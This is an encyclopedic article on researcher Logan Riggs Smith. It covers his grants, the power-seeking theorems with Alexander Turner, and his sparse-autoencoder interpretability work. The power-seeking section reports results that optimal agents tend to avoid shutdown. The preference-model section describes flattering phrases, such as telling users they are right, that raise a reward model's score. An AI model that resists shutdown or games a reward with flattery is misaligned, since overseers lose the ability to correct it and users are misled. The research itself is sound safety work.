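# Logan Riggs Smith: career and research in AI alignment and interpretability

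## Career, funding and the power-seeking theorems with Alexander Turner

Logan Riggs Smith is an independent researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In his first major paper, he, Alexander Turner and others proved theorems about when the best strategy in an environment is to keep options open, which they describe as seeking power. He later moved to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internal workings. In 2023 he co-wrote one of the first papers to apply sparse autoencoders to language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity from a few recognisable features. Since about 2025 he has worked on tensor-transformers, language models with multiplicative layers and attention, which researchers can analyse as one large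 mathematical object using only the weights.

### Names and positions

Smith publishes under several names. He is Logan Smith on the power-seeking paper, a name common enough that author databases can easily confuse him with other people. On the discussion site LessWrong, he posts as Elriggs or Logan Riggs. An account on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, gives the full name Logan Riggs Smith and the handle Elriggs, and lists the 2023 sparse autoencoder paper. The account loganriggs on the code-hosting site GitHub links him to the older power-seeking paper, which cites a program hosted there. Smith lists the same account on his profile at Manifund, a site where researchers raise money for projects.

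*Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) lists Smith at Mississippi State University, his earliest listed affiliation. From 2022 he lived at least partly on research grants. During his tensor-transformer experiments he was at Principles of Intelligence, a research organisation formerly called PIBBSS. In 2026 he was senior author on a paper with a team from MARS, a mentoring programme for alignment research, and gave his affiliation as "Independent". That year he also proposed a project to mentor at Pivotal, which runs AI safety research fellowships. On Manifund, Smith calls the tensor-transformer "one of the most underrated research directions" and says he has pursued "ambitious" interpretability, the reverse engineering of whole models, since the 2023 paper.

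In comments on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Riggs argued that convincing a few top researchers about AI risk was important but that convincing tens of thousands of others mattered too. He suggested expanding training programmes in response to the worry that the AI alignment field could not absorb so many people changing careers.

### Grants

The power-seeking paper's final acknowledgements list funders for Turner and the three other co-authors, but none for Smith. His first publicly recorded funding came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI risk. The fund's report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which covers the previous sixteen months, lists two awards to him. In January 2022 he received $40,000 to build language model tools that would help alignment researchers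 by giving feedback and generating content. In September 2022 he received another $40,000 as a six-month stipend for "continued work on shard theory", which studies how the rewards an agent gets in training shape its values.

In the fund's next report, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues list a further $40,000 in October 2023, this time for sparse autoencoders. They also write that the fund had supported Smith for two years at $40,000 every six months, which implies $160,000, but the three dated awards total $120,000. Outside their table of "other" grants, they describe one more $40,000 stipend to Smith, in nearly the same words as the January 2022 award. This may be a separate payment, which would account for the difference, or it may be the 2022 award described again, in which case one payment is missing from the entries that name him.

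A rate of $80,000 a year fits the fund's usual practice. Bergal and colleagues explain that managers often aim for about 70% of what the person could earn in industry, and that grantees get no health insurance or office space. Smith and his co-authors acknowledged the fund's support in papers from 2023 and 2024. The two reports stop at March 2024 and give no amounts for his later work. Zhang and colleagues explain that by then the fund had raised its bar for interpretability grants because other funders and employers had moved into the field.

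### The question behind the power-seeking paper

Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had each suggested that a highly capable agent would try to gain resources and avoid deactivation almost whatever its final goal, since both help with nearly any goal. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that some actions are useful for a wide range of ends, as driving to the airport is useful for most long journeys. Others thought this argument wrongly attributed human urges to machines. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador wrote in 2019 that artificial intelligence "never needed to evolve" and so had no survival instinct to drive it towards dominating others. Turner and colleagues set psychology aside and asked whether the structure of an environment alone makes power-seeking the best policy for most goals.

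The project seems to have begun as Turner's alone. In the acknowledgements of an early version, he writes in the first person singular and thanks Smith, who "lent significant help by providing a codebase" for exploring the power of different states. He also thanks Rohin Shah and Prasad Tadepalli, among others, for feedback. All three then became co-authors, with Smith second. Andrew Critch had joined by the time Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) published *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The documented part of Smith's contribution is software, and the published paper refers readers to his program for calculating power in small environments.

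### Defining power

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. It consists of states, actions, and a rule that gives the next state for each action in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a policy specifies the agent's action in each state. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines the weight given to later rewards, so a reward two steps away is multiplied by γ². An optimal policy maximizes the total discounted reward.

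Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve goals in general. To measure it they draw a reward function at random, with each state's reward coming independently from one distribution between 0 and 1, and work out how well an optimal agent would do from a given state s. The average over all such draws is the average optimal value, A(s, γ). If m is the mean reward of a single state, then

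POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × (A(s, γ) − m).

The subtraction removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent cannot control. The factor in front normalises the result, because discounted totals grow without limit as γ approaches 1. POWER is at least m, and equals m exactly when the agent has only one possible future.

Suppose an agent must go left or right. The left state leads only to ending A, while the right state lets the agent choose between endings B and C. Each ending lasts forever, and only the endings carry reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The left state's POWER is the mean reward, 1/2. The right state's POWER is 2/3, the expected maximum of two uniform draws, because an optimal agent takes the better ending.

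The agent should go left only if A has the highest reward of the three endings. The rewards are independent and identically distributed, so each ending is equally likely to be the best, and going right is optimal two-thirds of the time.

The discount rate, γ, matters when the routes differ in length. Turner and colleagues compare a state that offers two endings immediately with one that offers three endings after a one-step wait. The first has POWER 2/3 at any discount rate. The second has a weighted average of 1/2 for the wait and 3/4 for the choice among three, with weights 1 − γ and γ, so its POWER is higher only when γ exceeds 2/3. This is why the original title included the word "farsighted". An agent with γ at zero takes whatever is best on the next step, and instrumental convergence, as Turner and colleagues define it, disappears.

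The claim that optimal policies tend to seek power holds only under certain conditions, and it is not circular, even though POWER is defined through optimal behaviour. An appendix to the paper gives a counterexample. From the starting state, one move leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the move to the state with higher POWER is optimal for only a third of reward functions. That state can reach all three endings, but it is a longer route to two of them. Turner and colleagues computed the POWER figures directly, and they cite Smith's program at this point.

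### What "most reward functions" means

Independent, identically distributed rewards are a strong assumption. In the early version Turner conceded that without it "we could not prove much of interest", because someone could always choose a distribution that made any given part of the environment attractive. The 2021 paper avoids the assumption by counting rearrangements.

If the endings above have rewards of 0.9 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.1 for C, the agent should go left. If the rewards of A and B are swapped, it should go right. Every assignment that favours left has a partner like this that favours right, so left is best in at most half of the arrangements of any three rewards. Here there are six arrangements. The 0.9 falls on A in two of them and on B or C in the other four, so right is best in two thirds of them. This is the same fraction as before, but now it doesn't depend on any assumption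 about how likely the numbers were.

The general theorem has the same form, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives a compact version. Let F(s) be the set of futures available from state s, where each future records which states the agent visits and how much discounted time it spends in each. Suppose F(s) contains a copy of F(s'), meaning that some relabelling of the states turns every future available from s' into one available from s. Then s has at least as much power as s' "on most reward functions", in the paper's words. Formally, take any finite set of reward functions with credences attached and shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way. At least as many shuffles give s more power than s' as give s' more power than s.

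"Most" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary English. It means at least half of the rearrangements of each reward function, with every rearrangement counted equally. This count does not measure which reward functions engineers write. For example, if someone deliberately puts the 0.9 on A, the agent goes left every time.

Turner and colleagues also prove that agents maximising their average reward over an unending future tend to steer towards larger sets of possible terminal states. Such agents therefore tend to avoid shutdown, because a deactivated agent has only one terminal state, while an active one can usually still reach many. Their recurring example is dying in Pac-Man. In the 2019 version, they analysed a small grid world from Russell and Norvig's textbook, assuming identically distributed rewards and treating one of its eleven resting places as shutdown. They found that a sufficiently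 farsighted optimal policy avoids shutdown for 10/11 of reward functions, however complicated the steps needed to avoid it. Adding more resting places pushes the fraction closer to 1.

The 2021 theorem guaranteed only "at least half", well below 10/11. Turner and Tadepalli closed much of the gap in a follow-up that Smith did not co-write, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They return to a toy environment with one shutdown state and three other states where the agent can stay for good. If a reward function makes shutdown the best of the four, swapping shutdown's reward with that of each other state in turn gives three variants in which the agent should avoid shutdown. At least three quarters of the arrangements therefore favour avoiding it. With enough alternatives the fraction gets very close to one, and Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps one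 reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die at once.

### Whether the theorems apply to trained systems

The theorems concern optimal policies. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner defends these as "a reasonable formalization" of highly intelligent agents, and much of the later criticism disputes that claim. Training a neural network does not produce an optimal policy except on the simplest tasks. The network also need not treat reward as its goal. The training algorithm uses reward to adjust the network's weights, and the resulting dispositions could have little to do with maximising reward. If so, counting the reward functions whose optimal policies seek power does not show how likely a trained network is to seek it.

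The paper itself illustrates the first half of this objection. Turner and colleagues imagine an agent with astronomically many actions. From one state, half the actions lead to one ending and half to another. From a second state, nearly all the actions lead to a single ending, but two particular actions each lead to a different one. The second state has more POWER because it has three endings. But a learner that explores at random will practically never find the two rare actions, so the first state offers it more control. Turner and colleagues respond with a modified definition that uses the best policy the agent knows about rather than the optimal one. Under that definition, an agent can gain power by learning as well as by moving, but the new measure can rank states in the opposite order from the original.

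The claims became more cautious as the work went on. In an early version, Turner concluded that the best long-term policy for most real-world reinforcement learning agents is "malign". In the final version, he and his colleagues warn that learned policies are rarely optimal and that many real tasks are only partially observable, and they say they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. Not all readers heeded these caveats. Oliver Habryka evaluated Turner's applications at the Long-Term Future Fund, which in 2020 gave Turner $30,000 for the power-seeking work. Habryka thought the theorems were worth having, but in the report by Bergal and colleagues he regrets the formal presentation, which he says led people to "overinterpret the strength of its results". He adds that Turner seemed to regret it too.

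Turner later went further, warning that the paper may mislead people into thinking that optimal policies are practically useful for forecasting whether reinforcement learning will produce power-seeking systems. His criticism doesn't affect the mathematics, only its use as a description of the systems people train.

Turner and Tadepalli answered part of the objection in 2022 with *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. Instead, the agent's decision procedure must be retargetable, meaning that changing some parameter, which need not be a reward function, can aim the procedure at different outcomes. If there are more ways to redirect the procedure towards one set of outcomes than towards another, most settings of the parameter lead it to the first set.

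In the three-ending example, the tendency to go right depends little on optimality. An agent that picks the worst ending also goes right two times in three, because the lowest reward falls on B or C in four of the six arrangements. An agent that chooses at random, with odds that rise with reward, goes left more often than right only when A has more than half the probability. This requires A to have the highest reward, so it happens in at most two of the six arrangements. In his thesis, Turner presents the extension as carrying the theory over from optimal policies to "learned, real-world policies".

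This answers the complaint about optimality fairly well, but it helps less with the complaint about what is being counted. People and data select parameter settings for behaving well on some range of tasks, rather than picking them at random from all the rearrangements. Turner anticipated this point in his early version. He wrote that nobody expects engineers to build powerful agents with random goals, but that if random goals mostly give bad incentives, we should want a specific reason to believe that the intended reward function does not. That argument seems right, but how much it should worry anyone depends on how strongly training selects against the bad cases, which a theorem about symmetry cannot establish.

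The September 2022 grant is the closest thing to evidence of Smith's later thinking. It paid him to study how training rewards form an agent's inner values, a relation the optimal-policy theorems do not cover. Turner was also working on shard theory, and in April 2023 the fund approved a year's stipend for him to continue. Smith's choice of topic suggests that he, too, thought the step from reward to goals needed explaining, but a one-line grant description is weak evidence of what he thought of the 2021 paper.

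## Finding readable features with sparse autoencoders

Testing the claims of shard theory eventually requires looking inside a trained network. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to unrelated things. In one image model, a neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A polysemantic neuron's activity alone doesn't show which of these things the model has detected.

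The main suspected cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer produces for a given input, and a feature is a direction in the space of those vectors that represents one recognisable property of the input. A layer with 512 neurons can have at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. Overlapping features interfere when they are active together. If each is rarely active, this seldom happens, and the network can gain more from the extra features than it loses to interference. If the hypothesis is right, the readable features exist but are spread over many neurons, and the task is to find their directions.

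### The tuned lens and two replications

By March 2023 Smith was working on interpretability with EleutherAI, a research group that releases open language models. He is fifth of eight authors on *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a method for showing what a language model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. The older logit lens feeds the intermediate activation straight into the model's output step. The tuned lens first applies a learned translation into the form the final layer uses, which made the early predictions more accurate and less biased.

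Smith next took up an idea from Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge. In Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, they built artificial activations from a known set of features, with twice as many features as dimensions and only a few active at a time. They then trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct the activations, and were slightly surprised that it also recovered the original feature directions. The method still worked when the sparsity setting varied almost tenfold, or when the dictionary was up to eight times larger than the true set of features.

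Their results on a real language model were unclear, partly because nobody knows the model's true features to check them against. Instead, they compared dictionaries from separate training runs. They reasoned that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so a direction found in both is probably real. For each feature in one dictionary, they found the most similar feature in the other, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

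Conjecture's code was proprietary, so Hoagy Cunningham and Smith reproduced the artificial-data experiments and released their own code with *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. A couple of weeks later, Cunningham reported in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* that the method also worked on a tiny language model they trained themselves. The similarity scores fell into two clumps. Some features had close matches in larger dictionaries, while the rest matched about as well as random directions would. This suggested that training kept finding the same set of features. Robert Huben helped with this second replication, and he, Aidan Ewart and Sharkey became co-authors of the paper that followed.

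### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to output a copy of its input. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) set out their sparse version in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They run a language model over ordinary text and record the activation x at one layer for each token, a word or piece of a word. The encoder compares x with every direction in a learned dictionary, adds a bias b, and sets negative results to zero, an operation known as ReLU:

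c = ReLU(Mx + b)

Each row of the matrix M is one dictionary feature, a vector of length 1. The list c is the sparse code, which gives the strength of each feature for this input. The decoder then adds up the features in those proportions to produce the reconstruction x̂:

x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

Training adjusts M and b to make this loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(|c₁| + |c₂| + |c₃| + …)

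The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the total activity in the code multiplied by α. The features must have length 1, because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by using longer vectors and smaller numbers in the code. The network learns the features without labels.

For example, take a layer with two dimensions and a dictionary of three features, f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) and f₃ = (−0.6, −0.8), each with a bias of −0.1. If the activation is x = (2, 0.4), its dot products with the features are 2, −0.88 and −1.52. The bias lowers these to 1.9, −0.98 and −1.62, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which gives the code (1.9, 0, 0). The reconstruction is (1.9, 0), with a squared error of 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.17. If α is 0.3, the penalty is 0.3 × 1.9 = 0.57 and the loss is 0.17 + 0.57 = 0.74.

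The code (2.3, 0.5, 0) would rebuild x exactly, but its penalty would be 0.3 × 2.8 = 0.84, so the code with one active feature is better. If α is only 0.1, the exact code is better, with a total loss of 0.28 compared with 0.36 for the sparser one. α therefore determines how much accuracy the autoencoder gives up for a simpler code. When Cunningham and colleagues varied α, they found a smooth trade-off with no obvious best point. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into sparse features.

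### Six hundred features in one layer

In July 2023 Smith applied the method to Pythia-70M, an EleutherAI language model with 70 million parameters. He studied activations from the middle of one multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a transformer layer that processes each token's activation separately. Each of these activations has 2,048 numbers. In *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, he reported more than 600 monosemantic (single-meaning) features and guessed that 8,000 to 16,000 could be learned.

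Smith picked out promising features by comparing two dictionaries and then examined some by hand. His worked example had a similarity of about 0.99 between the dictionaries. He ran 500,000 tokens through the model and found that this feature was most active on dollar signs that open a formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. Because a feature might mean one thing when it is strong and another when it is weak, he also sampled from the whole range of activations. The dollar sign in a phrase about a "$100 billion tariff" produced an activation of only 0.14, compared with 5 for a strong case. He then put each token in the vocabulary in front of "for all $". The tokens that lowered the activation most were mainly related to money. When he subtracted the feature from the model's activations, only the predictions for LaTeX-related tokens appeared to change.

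He also checked that the autoencoder had not just rediscovered a single neuron. Depending on the method, he counted 3 to 80 neurons involved in the feature, or possibly several hundred.

The case study is fairly convincing about that one feature, but the total of 600 is less certain. Smith examined the 70 features with the highest similarity, at about two minutes each, so most of the total depends on the similarity measure. The measure can also miss real features. Most of the low-similarity features he first looked at were "dead", meaning they almost never activated. After training other dictionaries on more data, he reported finding more low-similarity features that seemed meaningful, so one dictionary had found features that another had not.

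The logit lens, which shows the words a feature promotes, gave no readable results for the MLP features. Smith had more success with the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. In *Really Strong Features Found in Residual Stream*, he reported more than 3,000 features there that clearly affected the model's predictions. Most stood for single words or small groups of words, but others responded to German text, surnames or the format of Stack Exchange posts. He noted that he had not yet compared the features with those from other methods. Cunningham made a first comparison that month in *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, using one residual stream layer and one MLP layer. The sparse features outperformed every alternative tested.

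### The 2023 paper

The full paper followed in September 2023. It covers Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, mainly their residual streams, which have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. To score thousands of features without reading them all, Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure from OpenAI. GPT-4 receives text fragments that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description, such as "legal terms and court case references". GPT-3.5 then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on ten other fragments, five that activate it strongly and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

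Cunningham and colleagues compared 150 sparse features per layer with the same number of directions from four other sources: the individual coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, and the statistical methods principal component analysis and independent component analysis (ICA). The sparse features scored far higher in the early layers. By layer 4 of Pythia-70M they were about level with ICA, and in the final layer they showed minimal improvement. The researchers suggest that later features may be harder to describe from the input text alone because they often matter for their effect on the output.

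These scores are limited evidence. A member of the team acknowledged in a comment on the announcement, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, that ICA had 10 to 50 times less data than the autoencoders. The scores are also modest in absolute terms. The first five features in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, averaging about 0.3. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) also reports that quality metrics for sparse autoencoders are broadly similar on trained models and randomly initialized ones.

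A good description also doesn't show that the model uses a feature, so the team ran a causal test. The model reads that Alice and Bob went to the store and that Alice gave a snack to someone, and it has to supply "Bob". This is the indirect object identification task. The team first ran a version of the sentence with Vanessa in place of Bob and recorded the activity of every feature. They then ran the original sentence and, at one layer, swapped in the recorded values for a chosen set of features F:

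x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ)fⱼ, summed over the features j in F.

c̄ⱼ is the recorded activity of feature j in the Vanessa sentence, and cⱼ is its activity in the original. If F contains the features that represent the name, the model should make the same predictions it made for the Vanessa sentence. An automated search over 50 examples ranked the features by how much swapping each one moved the model's predictions toward those predictions. At layer 11 of Pythia-410M, the sparse features reached a given level of agreement with fewer swaps and smaller edits than PCA components did. An autoencoder with α set to zero did not have this advantage, which suggests that the advantage came from sparsity.

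This seems better evidence than the description scores because it tests the model's own behaviour, but it covers only one simple task. The swaps also never reached full agreement, because the autoencoders do not rebuild activations perfectly. PCA does not have this limit.

The announcement names Smith as the contact for the monosemantic features and "auto-circuits", which correspond to the paper's case studies. One feature is active almost only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly makes the model less likely to predict the "s" in words such as "let's". Two other apostrophe features cover contexts like "I'll" and "don't". The team also studied a feature in the last layer of Pythia-70M that predicts a closing parenthesis. They removed features from the previous layer one at a time to see which ones the parenthesis feature depended on, then repeated the process for earlier layers to build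 a tree of causes through the whole model.

They had also tried to connect features in neighbouring layers using only the model's weights, without running any text through it, but found no meaningful connections. In the comments on the announcement, a team member blamed the MLP's nonlinearity, which means that multiplying a feature by the weights doesn't show what it becomes in the next layer.

Cunningham and colleagues describe two main limits. When they replaced the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the reconstructions, the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 25 to 40. In MLP layers, many features became inactive during training, and in a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score. The researchers' long-term hope is a complete list of a model's features that would guarantee it won't do dangerous things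 such as deceive people. Both limits matter because a list with gaps can't give that guarantee.

A training run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. The cloud company CoreWeave provided the computing through EleutherAI, which lists the paper among its own publications, and OpenAI donated credits for the scoring. The September 2023 version lists Cunningham, Ewart, Logan Riggs, Huben and Sharkey, with the first three as equal contributors. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) published it under the same title at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, with the authors listed as Huben, Cunningham, Smith, Ewart and Sharkey. Citations to "Cunningham et al." and "Huben et al." therefore often refer to the same work.

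### Anthropic's parallel work

On 4 October 2023, about two weeks after the announcement, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*. It uses nearly the same method as the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which it cites along with the earlier interim reports. In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, Huben calls the two projects "a form of replication" and says that both followed the lead of Sharkey, Braun and Millidge. The projects were not fully independent, since Bricken had commented on Conjecture's report and reproduced its artificial-data results. Still, the two teams got similar results on different models, which makes it less likely that either result was a fluke of one setup.

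Anthropic studied a much smaller language model in much more depth. The model had a single layer and, by Huben's estimate, about 200,000 parameters outside its word embeddings, compared with 19 million and 300 million for the two Pythia models. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activations from the model's 512 MLP neurons, while Cunningham and colleagues had used between 5 million and 50 million per autoencoder. Bricken's team also restarted dead features during training, which Cunningham's team had not done, and trained dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features.

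Bricken and colleagues explain why they gave up on training a language model to have single-meaning neurons from the start. Preventing superposition was not enough. For example, a model might have one on-off neuron and four equally common features, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model predicts that word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for the first two features, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings even without superposition, so superposition can't be the only cause of polysemantic neurons.

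### What a preference model rewards

In 2024 Smith and Jannik Brinkmann applied sparse autoencoders to a preference model, which reads a chatbot's response and outputs a single number, the reward, that predicts how much people would like it. Developers train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly, so it can learn the preference model's mistakes. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, with advice from Smith, had briefly tried something similar with small Pythia models in *Early Experiments in Reward Model Interpretation*.

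For *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Brinkmann trained autoencoders on six layers of an open 7-billion-parameter preference model, learning 32,000 features for each layer. Smith then selected the 2,000 pairs of responses with the largest gap in reward between the response people preferred and the one they rejected. Removing all 32,000 features one at a time would have been slow, so he first used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every removal at once from the model's gradients. He then removed the 300 features with the largest estimated effects one at a time to measure their actual effects. This took roughly a hundredth of the computation needed to test them all.

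Many of the features matched what a developer would want, such as staying on topic and using correct grammar, but others did not. Removing a feature for "I don't know" raised the reward of one response from 4.79 to 6.02. The model penalised web addresses so heavily that, on one test prompt, made-up addresses scored below an unrelated fact about Paris. Smith also wrote responses to exploit what he had found. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its reward, and so did telling users that they were right and the assistant was wrong.

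When Smith removed the matching features, the rewards moved in the expected direction, but usually only part of the way back. The features therefore affected the reward but usually didn't fully explain it. He could not change the reward using the features for famous names and films, and he tested only prompts shorter than 100 tokens.

One commenter found the features "very superficial" and doubted that a penalty on web addresses reflected anybody's preferences. The commenter asked whether sparse autoencoders could find only simple features or whether the preference model was that crude. The authors mostly blamed the model, which was built on GPT-J, an older language model. They guessed that it was "just very dumb" and said they would have been very surprised to see the same problems in ChatGPT's preference model. They also conceded that the autoencoder had split what should probably be one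 feature for web addresses into several.

Another commenter's count supports the idea that the crudeness came from the training data. Among pairs where only one response contained a secure web address, people rejected that response 940 times and preferred it 199 times, so a rule against web addresses would be right about five times in six on those pairs. For "I don't know" the split was much closer, 230 to 165. *What's In My Human Feedback?* later applied sparse autoencoders directly to this kind of data and found a small number of readable features in each of seven feedback datasets.

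A third commenter asked whether the autoencoders were needed. Staff at AI companies already read high-scoring responses, guess what the model is rewarding, and test the guess by editing a response. Smith and Brinkmann replied that features could do better, because an edit often changes several things at once. Someone who shortens a response to test the effect of length may also delete its final punctuation, and the features would reveal this. The advantage is plausible, but they did not compare the two methods. The post lists a baseline comparison as future work, and Smith wrote that he would focus on other sparse autoencoder projects for now.

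## What sparse autoencoders fail to explain

When Cunningham and colleagues replaced Pythia-70M's activations with their autoencoders' reconstructions, the model's predictions got worse, and larger and better autoencoders still have this problem. The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq estimates that inserting a state-of-the-art autoencoder at a single layer usually leaves a language model predicting text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a computation through several layers requires several autoencoders at once, which could make the predictions even worse.

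### Board games as an answer key

Nobody has a full list of the features in a language model, so it is hard to tell what an autoencoder has missed. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by using small transformers trained on chess and Othello. Smith was the sixth of nine authors and helped design the measures. The models receive only lists of moves, but earlier work had shown that they represent the position internally. Researchers can use the rules to work out the true position after every move, so they can test yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether there is a knight on f3. For chess there are 768 such questions, one for each of twelve kinds of piece on each of 64 squares.

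The team scored each autoencoder in two ways, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Coverage is the average performance of the single best feature for each question. Board reconstruction measures how well positions from new games can be rebuilt using only features that are right at least 95% of the time when they signal a fact about the board. On chess, the best autoencoders reached 0.48 for coverage and 0.85 for reconstruction. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the known answers, reached 0.98 on both, so the activations contained information that the autoencoders had lost. The two scores also revealed differences between autoencoders that looked equal on older measures. Doubling the dictionary size improved both scores but left the older ones unchanged.

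### Splitting the error

Smith's next paper examined the missing part directly. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, define the error as the activation minus its reconstruction:

error(x) = x − x̂

In the two-dimensional example in the previous section, the activation (2, 0.4) had the reconstruction (1.9, 0), so the error is (0.1, 0.4). For every activation that switches on only the first feature, the first coordinate of the error is 0.1 and the second equals the activation's second coordinate. A linear map with a constant term predicts these errors perfectly. But the activation (−1.2, 1.6) switches on the second feature instead, and its error is (−0.06, 0.08). The same map would predict (0.1, 1.6), so no single such map is right for both groups.

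Engels and colleagues look for the best compromise. They fit a matrix B that predicts the error from the activation as closely as possible, and divide the error in two:

linear error = Bx

nonlinear error = error(x) − Bx

An autoencoder is a fixed function, so the activation completely determines the error. Riggs Smith and his coauthors wanted to know how much of the error a linear map could recover from the activation.

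They tested 329 publicly available autoencoders, from the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections, on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They used about 247,000 activations from ordinary text, fitting the maps on 150,000 and measuring the results on the rest.

A linear map from the activation predicts about half of the error vector, though the share of variance explained ranges from 15% to 72% depending on the autoencoder. The size of the error is more predictable than its direction. A linear function of the activation explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. The map does more than correct for reconstructions that are systematically too short. The Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% too short, but if that explained the result, the predicted error would point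 the same way as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. The actual figure was around 0.5.

### What happens as autoencoders grow

Larger dictionaries leave less total error, but a linear map predicts a smaller share of it. In the middle layers these trends cancel, so with a fixed number of active features, the nonlinear error (the part the map cannot predict) stays a roughly constant fraction of the activation's variance as the dictionary grows by orders of magnitude. At other layers it fell somewhat, though there were too few autoencoders to be sure. Allowing more active features also reduced it, but this makes the representation less sparse and so harder to interpret.

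Larger autoencoders also have large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small autoencoder's error on each token by a single constant predicts a large one's error well.

Engels and colleagues extrapolate these trends to dictionary sizes that nobody has trained. On their fitted curve, total error levels off above the nonlinear error, so some linear error would also remain at any size. This prediction is extrapolated from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, whereas the nonlinear error was measured and stayed flat across the sizes tested.

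### What the two parts contain

Three experiments suggest that the split reflects a real difference between the linear and nonlinear error. The first tests whether a linear function can predict the error's squared length, as it should for a vector built from sparse features. Suppose an activation is a sum of two perpendicular features, each either off or on at a fixed strength, with strengths of 2 and 3. When both are on, the activation is (2, 3). Its squared length is 4 + 9 = 13, and its dot product with the fixed vector (2, 3) is also 13. When only the first is on, both numbers are 4. In the experiment, a linear function predicted the squared length of the linear error much better than that of the nonlinear error.

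In the second experiment, Engels and colleagues chose an autoencoder whose error had linear and nonlinear parts of about equal size, and trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features scored about five percentage points lower for interpretability. Both differences are modest and come from a single starting autoencoder.

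In the third experiment, they added each part of the error back to the reconstruction while the model was running. Each part restored the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so leaving out the nonlinear error harms the predictions about as much as its size would suggest.

They go beyond these measurements to suggest that the error has three sources: features the autoencoder has not yet learned, a dense component of the activation that no short list of features can describe, and mistakes the autoencoder itself introduces. They interpret the linear error as mostly the first two and the nonlinear error as mostly the third. To check this, they treated an autoencoder's reconstructions as real activations, so that they knew the true features, and added controlled amounts of noise to imitate the dense component and the introduced mistakes. Their estimates tracked the added noise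 closely, with correlations of 0.98 for the dense component and 0.90 for the mistakes. However, a similar check on sums of random vectors failed even with no noise added. They suspect that random vectors lack the structure of real features. This is plausible, but it means that their interpretation depends on real activations resembling the reconstructions rather than the sums of random vectors.

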